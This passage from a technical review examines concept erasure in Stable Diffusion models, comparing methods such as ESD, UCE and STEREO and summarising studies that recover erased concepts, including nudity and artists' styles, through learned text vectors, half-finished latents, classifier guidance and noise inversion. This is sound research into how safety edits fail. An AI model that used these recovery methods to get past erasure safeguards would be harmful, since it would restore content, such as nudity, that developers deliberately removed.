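odds = prior odds × exp(−(z − a)²/2s²) / exp(−(z + a)²/2s²) = prior odds × exp(2az/s²)

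When a latent lies exactly at the concept's mean, z = a, the exponent becomes 2a²/s². At s = 0.9, where noise dominates, the exponent is 0.47, and the concept's probability rises only from 1% to about 1.6%. At s = 0.5, the exponent is 6, which multiplies the odds by about 400 and raises the probability from 1% to about 80%.

A caption changes the prior odds but not the likelihood, because the noise is random and independent of the caption. The table gives the concept's probability for the same latent under three priors: 90% for a prompt that names the concept, 1% for no prompt, and 0.01% for a prompt that, after an edit, makes the concept less likely.

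| Noise scale s | Prior 90% | Prior 1% | Prior 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.7 | 98.6% | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 80% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At high noise, the word almost entirely determines the probabilities. As the noise falls, the columns converge because the latent supplies more of the evidence. The denoiser's best estimate of the clean image is the average of +1 and −1 weighted by these probabilities. With no prompt, the estimate is −0.97 at s = 0.9 and +0.61 at s = 0.5, so the unprompted denoiser moves the first latent away from the concept and the second towards it.

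Neutralising the word moves the model from the second column to the third. Reversing its effect moves the model to the fourth, but only while the prompt contains the word. Complete removal would mean a prior of exactly zero under every prompt, so that no latent could lead the model to draw the concept.

Real images differ in thousands of numbers at once, which makes the evidence far stronger. Suppose two clean latents differ by just 0.1 in each of Stable Diffusion's 16,384 numbers. At the concept's mean, the exponent is then about 19 even at s = 0.9, far more than enough to outweigh a 1% prior. This exaggerates the effect, because real cats vary a great deal and the numbers in a latent depend on one another. But the split into prior and evidence holds more widely. In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) derive it for mixtures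 of Gaussian clusters and then for more general classes. In both, the log-odds between two classes are the log of their prior ratio plus the evidence in the noisy sample. (In the Gaussian case they give all classes equal priors, so the first term is zero.) They also measured uncertainty about the class in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that it is resolved within limited ranges of noise.

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) examines when a sample's class becomes fixed during denoising. It stops a denoising run at an intermediate point, makes two copies of the noisy sample, and continues each with fresh noise. Copies made early often end in different classes, but after a certain point they nearly always end in the same one, because the class is already present in the noisy sample.

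Experiments that remove the text partway through a prompted run also suggest that the model can finish an image without it. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) found that a prompt conveys its information in the early steps, which set the overall shape, and that the model then fills in the details by itself. In *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024), ignoring cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 2.1 after the first ten steps left the final image essentially the same, while ignoring it during the early steps changed the image noticeably. These were unedited models, but there is little reason to expect that an edit that leaves the visual pathway alone would change how they complete a half-formed image.

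### Is the knowledge really outside the text pathway?

The argument so far has treated words and images as separate sources of information, though a denoiser could mix them more thoroughly. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues described the cross-attention weights as "a gateway to the prompt", and studies tracing where visual attributes come from partly support that description. If cross-attention instead supplied most of what makes a cat look like a cat, editing it could remove the model's ability to draw one, even if the convolutions and self-attention kept their weights.

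Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They first ran Stable Diffusion normally on a prompt for, say, an object in Van Gogh's style. They then added noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", which made the style disappear. In a third run, they kept the noise but at every step replaced one layer's activations with those from the normal run. If the style came back, they counted that layer as causal.

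In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer passed this test, at the last token of the subject. In the U-Net, causal layers were spread widely and differed between attributes. The U-Net's first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Many of the causal layers were convolutional blocks or self-attention layers, and cross-attention mattered little, apart from one layer for actions. In some cases, restoring one layer brought the image close to the original even after noise had corrupted all the text vectors.

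That suggests the visual pathway holds a large share of the knowledge. But the copied activations came from a prompted run, so they already contained whatever the prompt had contributed. Copying them shows that the layer carries information about Van Gogh during such a run, but not that it could produce the style if the prompt had never mentioned him.

A follow-up by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, seems at first to point the other way. They gave most cross-attention layers a prompt with "in the style of" a named artist, and gave a few neighbouring layers a prompt without the artist. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt at two neighbouring layers was enough to remove a style, and another pair controlled objects. In the larger SD-XL, three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough. They also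 found that SD-XL and DeepFloyd lack the single causal place in the text encoder, so it is not a general property of text-to-image models.

These results show where the prompt controls the image. The word "Van Gogh" takes effect through a few layers, and blocking it there stops the effect. The brushstrokes may still come from elsewhere in the model, just as removing a lamp's switch from the circuit turns off the light without affecting the bulb. Identifying the important layers also doesn't measure how much of the knowledge they hold. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) can rank a model's blocks by their importance for a style or character, but it has to generate and score images to determine how many blocks are enough.

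Bae and colleagues provide the best evidence against a clean split. They studied the fixed linear maps that cross-attention uses to turn text vectors into visual features in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They decomposed each map into simple components and ranked these by how much their output changed when a prompt mentioned the concept. Switching off the top 15% to 20% removed the concept. They then switched off everything in these maps except the concept's components. For painters' styles, the model drew pure stylistic patterns with no scene, and for nudity, it drew complete human figures.

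So cross-attention contributes visual content, and the content for a style is recognisable by itself. This suggests that editing cross-attention may remove more of a style than of an object or a body, if the style depends more on what the words add. But the convolutions and self-attention were still running during these tests, so switching off cross-attention components can't show whether the small set that produced a whole figure encodes the figure itself or a cue that the visual pathway completes.

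Shi and colleagues studied the same issue in models that had already undergone erasure. They recorded how the original model's internal features differed between paired prompts such as "cat" and "dog", then added a fixed direction built from those differences to the edited model's activations, without changing the weights or the prompts. Counting the better of two ways to choose where to add the direction, they recovered the concept in 26 of 28 combinations of erasure method and concept when the concept was an object or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 when it was a style or a copyrighted character or logo. In a stricter test on new scenes, with cats erased by UCE, adding the direction produced a detectable cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for a random direction and 21 for the original model.

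The edited U-Nets could evidently still turn a cat-like signal into a cat, at least some of the time. But the signal came from the original model, and Shi and colleagues leave open how much each edited model contributed. The failure with styles is also hard to interpret, because a different kind of direction recovered the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner.

Another of their measurements shows a limit to how far a latent can replace a word. They gave the original and the UCE-edited model identical latents, taken from the original model's runs, and compared the features that distinguish "cat" from "dog" prompts. At the three places they measured, the typical feature kept only 3% to 13% of its original contrast in the edited model. The latents from the "cat" runs would often have contained a cat by then, but this image evidence did not restore the features. They chose these features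 because the edit had weakened them, so the result is weaker evidence about the features that the edit spared.

The division into two pathways accurately describes where text enters the model, but only roughly describes where visual knowledge is stored. The argument about cross-attention edits relies on this division, and should be weaker for styles than for objects. The proof for text-encoder edits holds without it, because those edits leave the entire denoiser unchanged, including cross-attention.

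### What the argument predicts

Several research groups have hypothesized that removing the link from word to concept leaves the image prior in place. Xiang and colleagues, in their paper on VisualErase, suggest that redirecting text does not necessarily remove the model's ability to generate the concept. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, go further and propose that a deterministic route to the erased concept persists and needs no text. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe two ways erasure might work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit redirects the model when a prompt names the concept, but the model's knowledge of the concept may remain. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely under any input.

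The derivation gives each kind of edit its own test.

| Edit | Expected result | Result that would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | The same noise and text vectors give the original model's image | None is possible unless the denoiser has changed |
| Cross-attention | With an empty prompt, the concept appears about as often as before | The concept disappears from unprompted images while other subjects remain |
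| Fine-tuning under one prompt | The model often completes a half-formed image of the concept when it has no prompt | The model turns such images into something else but completes other subjects normally |

The comparison with other subjects is essential because an edited model that can't complete anything has lost its general ability to draw, not just the erased concept.

The two-image example also indicates how to test for the remaining prior. Given an empty prompt and random noise, a model should rarely draw a rare concept, because the concept's prior is low. A handful of unprompted images without nudity therefore can't show whether the prior is gone, and the erased model's rate has to be compared with the original's. When the model starts from a partly noised image of the concept, the concept should return more often as the noise falls. But the last steps are uninformative, because removing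 a little noise from an almost complete cat takes no knowledge of cats. The most useful latents are noisy enough that they could still become several different pictures.

ESD trains a model to steer away from a concept when the prompt names it. If the visual pathway is intact, the edited model should complete a half-formed picture of the concept more readily with an empty prompt than with one that names the concept. If the edit had destroyed the visual knowledge, the empty prompt would have no such advantage. Robustness to reworded prompts should also be a poor predictor of robustness to chosen latents, except where the method's training has changed the visual layers.

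## What does an erased model produce when it is given no word for the concept?

The simplest test is to leave the prompt empty, start from random noise and count how often the concept appears. The sampler then follows the unconditional prediction at every step, so the images are as close as one can get to samples from the image prior. Since no prompt, chosen noise or partial picture can supply the concept, any church the edited model draws comes from its own weights.

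### How many unprompted pictures would it take?

A result of zero churches is much harder to interpret, because most concepts rarely appear in unprompted pictures. Suppose the original model draws the concept in one unprompted picture out of 1,000. The chance that n pictures include at least one example is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% only at n = 2,995. A researcher who generates 100 pictures has about a 10% chance of seeing the concept even if the edit changed nothing.

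Testing whether an edit has weakened the prior takes more pictures than seeing the concept once, because a researcher has to compare how often the concept appears before and after the edit. The last column of the table gives the number of pictures each model must draw for an 80% chance of detecting that the edit has halved the rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Original model's rate | Pictures for a 95% chance of seeing the concept once | Pictures per model to detect a halving |
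|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | about 430 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 470,000 |

Even a complete disappearance takes more than 3,000 pictures from each model to establish. If the original model draws the concept once in every 1,000 pictures, it would produce about three examples in 3,000. If the edited model produced none, that would be weak evidence of a change, because even if the two models were identical, there would be a one in eight chance that all three examples came from the original.

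The detector's false alarms can also outnumber the real examples. If it wrongly flags the concept in 1% of pictures, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 false alarms and three real examples. Unprompted pictures are probably also harder to classify than prompted ones, because they are made without the guidance that improves picture quality.

A paired design would need fewer pictures from the edited model. With deterministic sampling, a researcher could record which random starting noises the original model turns into churches without a prompt, then run the edited model on the same noises. If the edit left the prior unchanged, most of them should still become churches. The original model would still have to generate thousands of pictures to produce a few churches.

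No study appears to have sampled erased models with an empty prompt and random noise on the scale that the table calls for, or to have estimated their unconditional likelihood directly. Liu and Zhang observed in 2025 that researchers studying the fragility of erasure had looked almost exclusively at prompts. The closest result is in *ErasureBench* (2026), where an empty prompt recovered the erased object more than half the time in most categories, but the starting noise came from inversion. Most evidence about the prior therefore comes from experiments that give the model some kind of hint.

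### Concepts that the rest of the scene brings back

One such hint is an ordinary prompt about something else. It causes latent concept persistence in Semantic Surgery, the method that subtracts a concept from the text vectors. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the word "road" leads the denoiser to draw trees even though the developer has asked for them to be left out.

Subtraction fails here because the method's first pass subtracts only the forbidden concepts that score above a threshold. The score measures how strongly the prompt's text vectors point towards each concept. A prompt about a road may score too low for trees, and then the program passes it to the denoiser unchanged.

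If a detector finds trees in the picture, a second pass runs. The strength of its subtraction is the largest score among the concepts to be removed, taken from either the text or, scaled down, the detector. The prompt contained little of "tree" to begin with, so the second pass pushes the text past neutral, to something like "a road with the opposite of trees".

Xiong and colleagues support the second pass with a bound. Let R be the risk that the concept returns, and ρ the strength of the subtraction. Then

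R after the second pass ≤ R before it − C · ρ + terms of order ρ²

for some positive C. The proof assumes that the risk changes smoothly with the text vectors and that the subtracted direction is one along which the risk falls. The second assumption does most of the work. The bound also guarantees an improvement only when ρ is small enough for the first-order term to dominate, so some concepts might not give way at all.

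The two passes together worked very well on nudity. A detector counted exposed body parts in the images each model generated from the I2P benchmark, where many prompts don't mention nudity.

| Method | Exposed body parts detected |
|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 751 |
| ESD-x | 410 |
| UCE | 165 |
| MACE | 123 |
| ESD-u | 55 |
| Semantic Surgery, both passes | 1 |

Xiong and colleagues credit the second pass with much of this result. But the first pass alone was enough against prompts that other researchers' programs had built to evade erasure. Only 1.05% of 380 prompts from Ring-A-Bell succeeded, and none from UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's weights to search for prompts. Those prompts have to carry the concept in their text vectors, where the first pass can find it, whereas a prompt for a road carries no such trace of trees.

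Latent concept persistence shows that a denoiser can draw a concept without its word, but it doesn't show that the visual pathway supplies the concept. The vectors for "road" pass through cross-attention, and the features they add may already include roadside greenery. Other tokens can also carry traces of the concept, so some of what seems to come from the prior may come from text information that the subtraction missed. A stronger subtraction helps, which is consistent with both explanations.

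The choice of pathway can't explain the whole difference between the methods in the table. ESD-x left more than half of the detections in place, as one would expect if it mainly weakened the word "nudity", but UCE left far fewer even though it also edits only cross-attention.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) made the most thorough attempt to test erased models by means other than the prompt. They distinguish guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal, which correspond to the two terms in the guidance equation. Avoidance changes the prompt's steering, ∇ log p(c | x), and destruction changes the image prior, ∇ log p(x).

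They erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time: ten objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a garbage truck, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They compared seven erasure methods and generated more than 100,000 images. Five of the methods were UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u and STEREO. The other two work from pictures of the concept:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. The developer shows the model captioned pictures of the concept and adjusts the weights so that it predicts their noise *less* accurately.
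- The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better. It then takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.

The distinction first came from prompting erased models with the name of the missing concept. In an earlier workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues generated 25 images per concept from each edited model and measured how much the images varied. The two ESD variants produced a wide range of substitutes, while gradient ascent and task vectors repeatedly produced one particular substitute, which the paper calls a "memory sink".

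Lu and colleagues argue that after destruction the prompt still guides sampling towards the concept, but pictures of it have become unlikely, so the sampler produces the nearest likely alternative. After avoidance the prompt gives no such guidance, and the result can be almost anything. To check whether erasure had created the substitutes, they searched for a text vector that would make the original model draw each one. The original drew them about as consistently as the edited model did, so it could already produce them before erasure.

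The variety of the substitutes is evidence of how strongly the prompt steers the model, but only indirect evidence about the prior. Lu and colleagues therefore added several probes, which are tests for traces of the concept. None of them estimates the prior p(x) itself, even though destruction is defined in terms of it.

### Searching for the right text

The first probes use the text input. One, textual inversion, searches for a text vector that makes the edited model reproduce a set of pictures of the concept. Its recovery rate was 71.2% for UCE, 65.9% for ESD-x, 58.2% for RECE and 31.8% for ESD-u, but only about 6% for STEREO and task vectors, and 0.6% for gradient ascent. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for a prompt, had a lower recovery rate for most methods, including 26.8% for UCE and 7.2% for RECE.

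A failed text search can mean that the concept is gone or that the model still has it but text no longer triggers it. A successful search is also inconclusive, because it uses pictures of the concept, and the vector it finds may contain some of the information that the test is meant to find in the model.

### Finishing a half-made picture

In the completion probe, the original model starts a picture of the concept and the edited model finishes it. Lu and colleagues handed the latent over after 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps. Under Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, noise still makes up about 96% of the latent's variance after the tenth step, so the edited model must still produce nearly all of the visible image.

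The table below compares these results with how often each edited model draws the concept from pure noise. The last column gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the prompted concept, for concepts the edit was meant to spare. The ten-step figures come from the preprint. All figures cover only the ten objects, because the classifier doesn't recognise painters' styles.

| Method | Concept drawn from pure noise | After 5 steps by the original | After 10 steps by the original | Other concepts drawn correctly |
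|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

When the original model completed its own pictures, the classifier detected the concept in 78.0% of them. The rates for the edited models rise with the number of steps the original model has taken, which is expected if a half-formed image can prompt the concept in place of the word. For UCE, five steps by the original model raised the rate from 4.4% to 42.7%.

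These completions used a prompt that named the concept, such as "a picture of a garbage truck", so this isn't the empty-prompt test needed to check the argument. That matters less for UCE, because Lu and colleagues had it replace each concept with the empty prompt, which should give the edited word roughly the same effect as no word. Their UCE result is therefore the closest of the seven to an unprompted completion, though not an exact match, because the edit doesn't fully cover the other tokens in the prompt.

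For the same reason, 78.0% is too high a benchmark for UCE. The original model had a working prompt throughout. A fairer comparison would have the original model finish the same latents with an empty prompt, and its rate would probably be below 78.0%. Some or all of the gap between 62.1% and 78.0% could therefore come from the missing word rather than from damage to the visual pathway.

With ESD, the bias is in the opposite direction. Its training target makes the concept's prompt steer generation away from the concept, yet the ESD models still recovered it in 37% to 55% of cases. This is stronger evidence of a surviving prior than the same rates would be under an empty prompt. However, Lu and colleagues trained their ESD copies for only 200 updates, compared with 1,000 in the original ESD experiments, and longer training might have removed more.

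ESD-u's rate rose by only 4.4 points between the fifth and the tenth step, little more than the spread between runs, whereas UCE's rose by almost 20. ESD-u changes the visual layers, so it may have partly lost the ability to complete the object. Alternatively, the ability may be intact and the prompt may be suppressing it. Running the same completions with an empty prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

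RECE and STEREO, the two text-robust methods, also held up less well against completion than against text searches. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the concept from RECE 7.2% of the time, while completion after ten steps recovered it 45.4% of the time. For STEREO, the figures were 3.7% and 21.2%.

### Filling in a hidden region

The inpainting probe hides the middle of a picture of the concept and has the edited model fill it in, again using the concept's own prompt. The recovery rate was between 61.7% and 69.1% for all seven methods, compared with 77.7% for the original model.

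These rates almost certainly overstate how much of the concept the models retain. The mask covered about 19% of the picture, so a classifier run on the whole image can recognise a church from the unmasked part. Gradient ascent's results are evidence of this, since it scored 61.7% here but completed only 3.2% of half-made pictures.

Lu and colleagues avoided this problem with their other measure, the CLIP score, by computing it only on the filled-in region. The original model averaged 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. Each has a standard deviation of two to three points, so many of the differences are small by comparison. The order also fits poorly with a clean division into two kinds of erasure, because ESD-u filled the gap less faithfully than gradient ascent, the clearest example of destruction.

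### Adding noise along the way

Another probe adds fresh noise at each sampling step. Under deterministic sampling, an edited model may steer the latent onto a path that avoids the concept. The noise moves the latent off that path, and the model may still complete the concept from some of the new positions. This probe also uses the concept's own prompt, without pictures of the concept or a search for better text.

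Lu and colleagues found the erased concept close to 0% of the time with deterministic sampling. An ordinary random sampler raised this rate considerably, and extra noise raised it further.

| Method | Ordinary random sampler | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 16.9% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 20.4% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 13.0% | 27.7% |

Some of the gain in the extra-noise figures may come from having more attempts. For each prompt, the researchers made 24 attempts with different amounts of noise and kept the image with the highest CLIP score for the concept. For UCE, the extra noise added only five points to the result from an ordinary random sampler.

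Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that adding noise gives the edited model a nonzero probability of producing the concept. It assumes that the model still carries weak signals of the concept in some latents, then uses a theorem about random processes to show that noise can move the sampler close to those latents. That assumption is most of what needs to be proved. The conclusion is also very weak, because Gaussian noise gives every region of the latent space some probability, however tiny. The measured rates are much better evidence than the proof.

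The rates were lower for the other methods: 13.0% for RECE, 11.0% for task vectors, 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO.

### Replacing the word with a classifier

The final version of the study added a probe that fits the argument about the image prior especially well. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate, from a noisy latent, the probability that the finished picture will show the concept. At each denoising step, the classifier's gradient nudges the latent to raise that probability. In the guidance equation, the classifier supplies ∇ log p(c | x) and the edited model supplies ∇ log p(x). If erasure has damaged only the model's own ability to steer towards the concept, the classifier's gradient should bring the concept back.

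Lu and colleagues tried it with and without extra noise.

| Method | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance and extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vectors | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

With both, UCE and ESD-x drew the erased objects nearly as often as the original model does when prompted by name. The denoiser must contribute a good deal in the cases where guidance works, because the same kind of guidance produced almost nothing after gradient ascent, which had damaged the model's own ability to draw the object. That result makes it less likely that the objects came from the classifier, which had learned what they look like.

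Task vectors don't fit neatly into either category. Text searches and half-finished images rarely brought the concept back, which suggests it was destroyed, but classifier guidance restored it in nearly a third of cases. STEREO resisted classifier guidance alone, but the concept returned more often once the researchers added noise. Lu and colleagues accept that the two categories are not absolute. They work better as a scale, with UCE and ESD-x near one end and gradient ascent near the other.

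### The price of destroying the concept

Gradient ascent resisted nearly every probe, but the model then drew other concepts correctly only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% after UCE (last column of the completion table). Accuracy was this low even though Lu and colleagues kept training short, at 60 steps for most concepts and 10 for two, because longer runs were likely to degrade the whole model.

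Gradient ascent also made the model worse at drawing other concepts, but this general decline can explain only part of its poor performance on the erased one. It cut the success rate on other concepts by about a third, from about 78% in the original model, whereas it cut completions of the erased concept by 96%. A stricter control would have the edited model finish half-made pictures of the other concepts too, because drawing a golf ball from scratch and finishing one that another model began are different tasks.

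Of the seven methods, the four that left the model able to draw other concepts correctly more than 70% of the time also let it recover the erased concept in at least 36.9% of ten-step completions. The other three kept recovery below 22%, but accuracy on other concepts fell to about 60% or less. Lu and colleagues see a trade-off here and suggest that destroying a concept also distorts how the model represents related ones. Seven methods on one model can't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. A method can also do much of this damage without fully erasing the concept. STEREO harmed other concepts about as much as gradient ascent did, but the model still finished the erased object in about one case in five.

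## Why does erasure that withstands text attacks fail against latent attacks?

The earliest broad attempt to recover erased concepts also used text. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven erasure methods from the first nine months of that year. They used textual inversion to learn a new text vector for each erased concept, without changing the models' weights. A classifier recognised erased objects in 9.9% of images when the prompt named them and in 57.9% when it contained the learned vectors instead. For the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the rate rose from 8.2% to 67.1%.

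Two of the seven methods only adjust the sampling and edit no weights. For the other five, the average for objects rose from 3.5% to 50.0%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. These averages include some cases where the attack failed. Forget-Me-Not trains the cross-attention layers to attend less to the concept's words. After it had erased churches and springer spaniels, the learned vectors recovered neither in 500 images each.

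Pham and colleagues suspected that the methods were filtering inputs, blocking the concept's name and related prompts while other text could still make the model draw the concept. In support, they found that vectors learned on an edited model also made the original model draw the concept. They also tested whether textual inversion can produce a concept that a model has never learned. Textual inversion worked much worse on concepts that were rare in the training data, and on a digit left out of the training of a small model on handwritten digits.

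Later methods such as AdvUnlearn and STEREO were designed to resist text attacks. The best of them do so very well, but their training never tests them against starting noise chosen by an attacker.

### What a latent attack varies

Let h(c, z) be 1 if an edited model draws the erased concept when sampling deterministically from text vectors c and starting noise z, and 0 otherwise. A text attack searches for a c that maximizes the average of h(c, z) over random starting noise. Hardening a model against text attacks means keeping that average low for every c the search can find.

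A pure latent attack sets the prompt c to empty and searches for a single latent z with h(∅, z) = 1. It does not change the weights produced by the erasure method, and guidance has no effect.

The average can be low even if such a z exists. Suppose one starting noise in a billion leads the unprompted model to draw a church. The average would be one in a billion, and someone sampling at random would almost certainly never see the church. But someone who already has a picture of a church can use inversion to trace it back to a suitable noise. A model can therefore pass every text test and still fail this one.

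The test requires access to the weights and control of the starting noise. Anyone who downloads an open model has both, but a person typing prompts into a website normally has neither. The test also requires a picture of the concept, so the noise may carry information about that picture.

### Tracing erased pictures back to noise

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) proposed that a properly erased model should have no likely starting noise that produces a good picture of the concept. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts. For each picture of an erased concept, they used inversion to find a starting noise in the edited model, regenerated the picture from that noise, and measured how closely the copy matched the original and how likely the noise was.

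The likelihood of a noise vector z under the standard Gaussian distribution depends only on its length:

−log p(z) = (k/2) · log 2π + ‖z‖²/2

Here k is 16,384, the number of values in the latent. Random noise has a length of about 128, for which the formula gives a value of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The formula depends on a vector's length but not its pattern, so a noise vector with a faint trace of a church is rated exactly as likely as an ordinary one of the same length. The most likely vector is all zeros, which is a bad starting point because it produces a poor picture.

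Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore used a relative measure. They calculated the distance between the likelihoods of the noises for pictures of the erased concept and those of random noise, then divided it by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A value near 1 means that the noises for the concept are about as typical as those for the photographs. If erasure had made the concept unlikely, the value should be high. The table compares this value with the original model's and shows how often a classifier found the concept in the regenerated pictures.

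| Concept | Relative distance, original model | Relative distance, edited models | Concept detected, original model | Concept detected, edited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Church | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 | 96% | 96% |
| Parachute | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 | 78% | 76–78% |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 | 82% | 80–86% |
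| Van Gogh's style | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 | 88% | 88% |

Erasure barely changed the detection rates. The relative distances vary more between concepts than between the original model and most of its edited copies, so they mainly reflect the kind of picture being inverted. Even at the largest distance in the table, 2.43 for parachutes erased with ESD, the likelihoods overlapped with those of ordinary photographs.

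Some of the low values are misleading because the erasure also made ordinary photographs less typical. For nudity, EraseDiff scored 0.54 and Scissorhands 0.80, which makes nude pictures look more typical than ordinary photographs. The noises for nude pictures were five to seven times as far from random noise as in the original model. The ratio fell because the noises for ordinary photographs were even further from random noise, at 12 to 14 times their original distance. Both methods had badly damaged image quality when Zhang and colleagues used them to erase nudity.

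Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several noises that produce the same picture. They started from at least ten unrelated photographs and adjusted the latent of each until it decoded to the target picture, then traced each latent back to a starting noise. These noises were far apart, with average cosine distances of 0.61 to 0.81, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Each produced a recognisable version of the target, though usually a less exact copy than before.

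Distances below 1 mean that the noises had something in common. If each noise is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, the shared part accounts for roughly 20% to 40% of the variance and may carry the picture. The variety also begins with the decoder, which erasure leaves unchanged and which turns many different latents into nearly the same pixels. The original model had just as many of these noises as the edited models did. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that complete erasure may be intractable. Their result does show that blocking a list of known noises would not work, but a method that changed how the denoiser responds to all such noises would not need a list.

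One weakness of the experiment as a test of the visual pathway is that inversion can reproduce images the model would not naturally draw. When Rusanovsky and colleagues cut up a picture of a church and shuffled the pieces, an edited model could still roughly regenerate the jumble. However, the copy was much worse than that of the intact church, and the noise that produced it was about seven standard deviations less likely than average random noise. Checking both the quality of the copy and the likelihood of the noise therefore gives some protection against false recoveries.

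The model also received each picture's caption during inversion, so the text pathway was still active. A caption that names the concept could hinder recovery under ESD, but its other words could help. Removing the text avoids this ambiguity.

### Recovering a style with an empty prompt

Xiang and colleagues did this in TINA, using an empty prompt for both inversion and regeneration. That makes inversion harder. Each sampling step uses the noise prediction for the noisier latent, but inversion runs the step backwards and doesn't yet have that latent. Ordinary inversion instead uses the prediction for the latent it already has, and the errors accumulate. TINA corrects each latent until it satisfies the exact sampling equation.

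After ESD had erased the tench, ordinary inversion with a prompt recovered it in 30% of cases and TINA in 70%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the edited model's resistance to the prompt. Rusanovsky and colleagues also used captions, but with a more accurate form of inversion, and recovered the tench after ESD in 78% of cases. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have been inversion error.

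In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues followed this with TINA+. The first version could reproduce pictures even with an untrained network, so TINA+ also penalises routes whose latents are too weak for their noise level. The two studies cover twelve erasure methods. TINA+ tests them on four kinds of concept (nudity, a painter's style, objects and celebrities' faces), but tests each method only on concepts it was designed to erase.

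For Van Gogh's style, the researchers started with pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted the style as recovered when a classifier ranked Van Gogh first among 129 styles. The table gives the best result from five prompt-search methods, the result from a learned text vector, and the result from TINA+. It also includes two erasure methods not yet described. Ablating Concepts trains the model to treat the concept's prompt like a more general one, and SPM adds a small adapter. The figures for the original model and the learned vectors come from the VisualErase paper, by Xiang and colleagues.

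| Erasure method | Best prompt search | Learned text vector | Chosen noise, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| SPM | 88% | 36% | 74% |
| Ablating Concepts | 77% | 14% | 72% |
| RECE | 64% | 40% | 72% |
| MACE | 56% | 26% | 72% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56% | 18% | 70% |
| ESD | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% |

The baseline for the last column is 76% rather than 100%, because the classifier recognised Van Gogh in only 38 of the 50 pictures when the original model regenerated them. It recognised him in 34 of AdvUnlearn's versions, a difference that could easily be chance, and in 23 of STEREO's, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

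AdvUnlearn's design nearly guarantees its result on this test, because the default version leaves the denoiser unchanged and can affect the test only through the empty prompt's vectors. AdvUnlearn also doesn't stop every text attack. It blocks nearly all the prompts, but a learned text vector still recovers the style in 44% of cases.

STEREO is the harder test because it withstands both kinds of text attack and fine-tunes the denoiser. In the failed cases Xiang and colleagues show from the first version of TINA, the edited model kept the layout of the target picture but lost Van Gogh's brushwork and bold colours. They suggest that STEREO's training disturbed the visual representations of the style as well as the link to its name. This also fits the evidence that cross-attention contributes more to styles than to objects. STEREO removed more than the link to the name, but its erasure was partial,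 since the style still came back in 46% of cases.

For Van Gogh, the erasure methods that are harder to attack with prompts also tend to be somewhat harder to attack through the latent. The order of the eight methods is nearly the same in the first and last columns. This partly contradicts the argument from the mechanism, which predicted that resistance to prompts would be a poor guide to resistance to chosen noise. But resistance to prompts is still a poor guide to how well the latent attack works, because the success rate of prompt searches ranges from 88% down to 0%, while that of chosen noise stays between 60% and 74% for every method except STEREO.

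### Faces and objects

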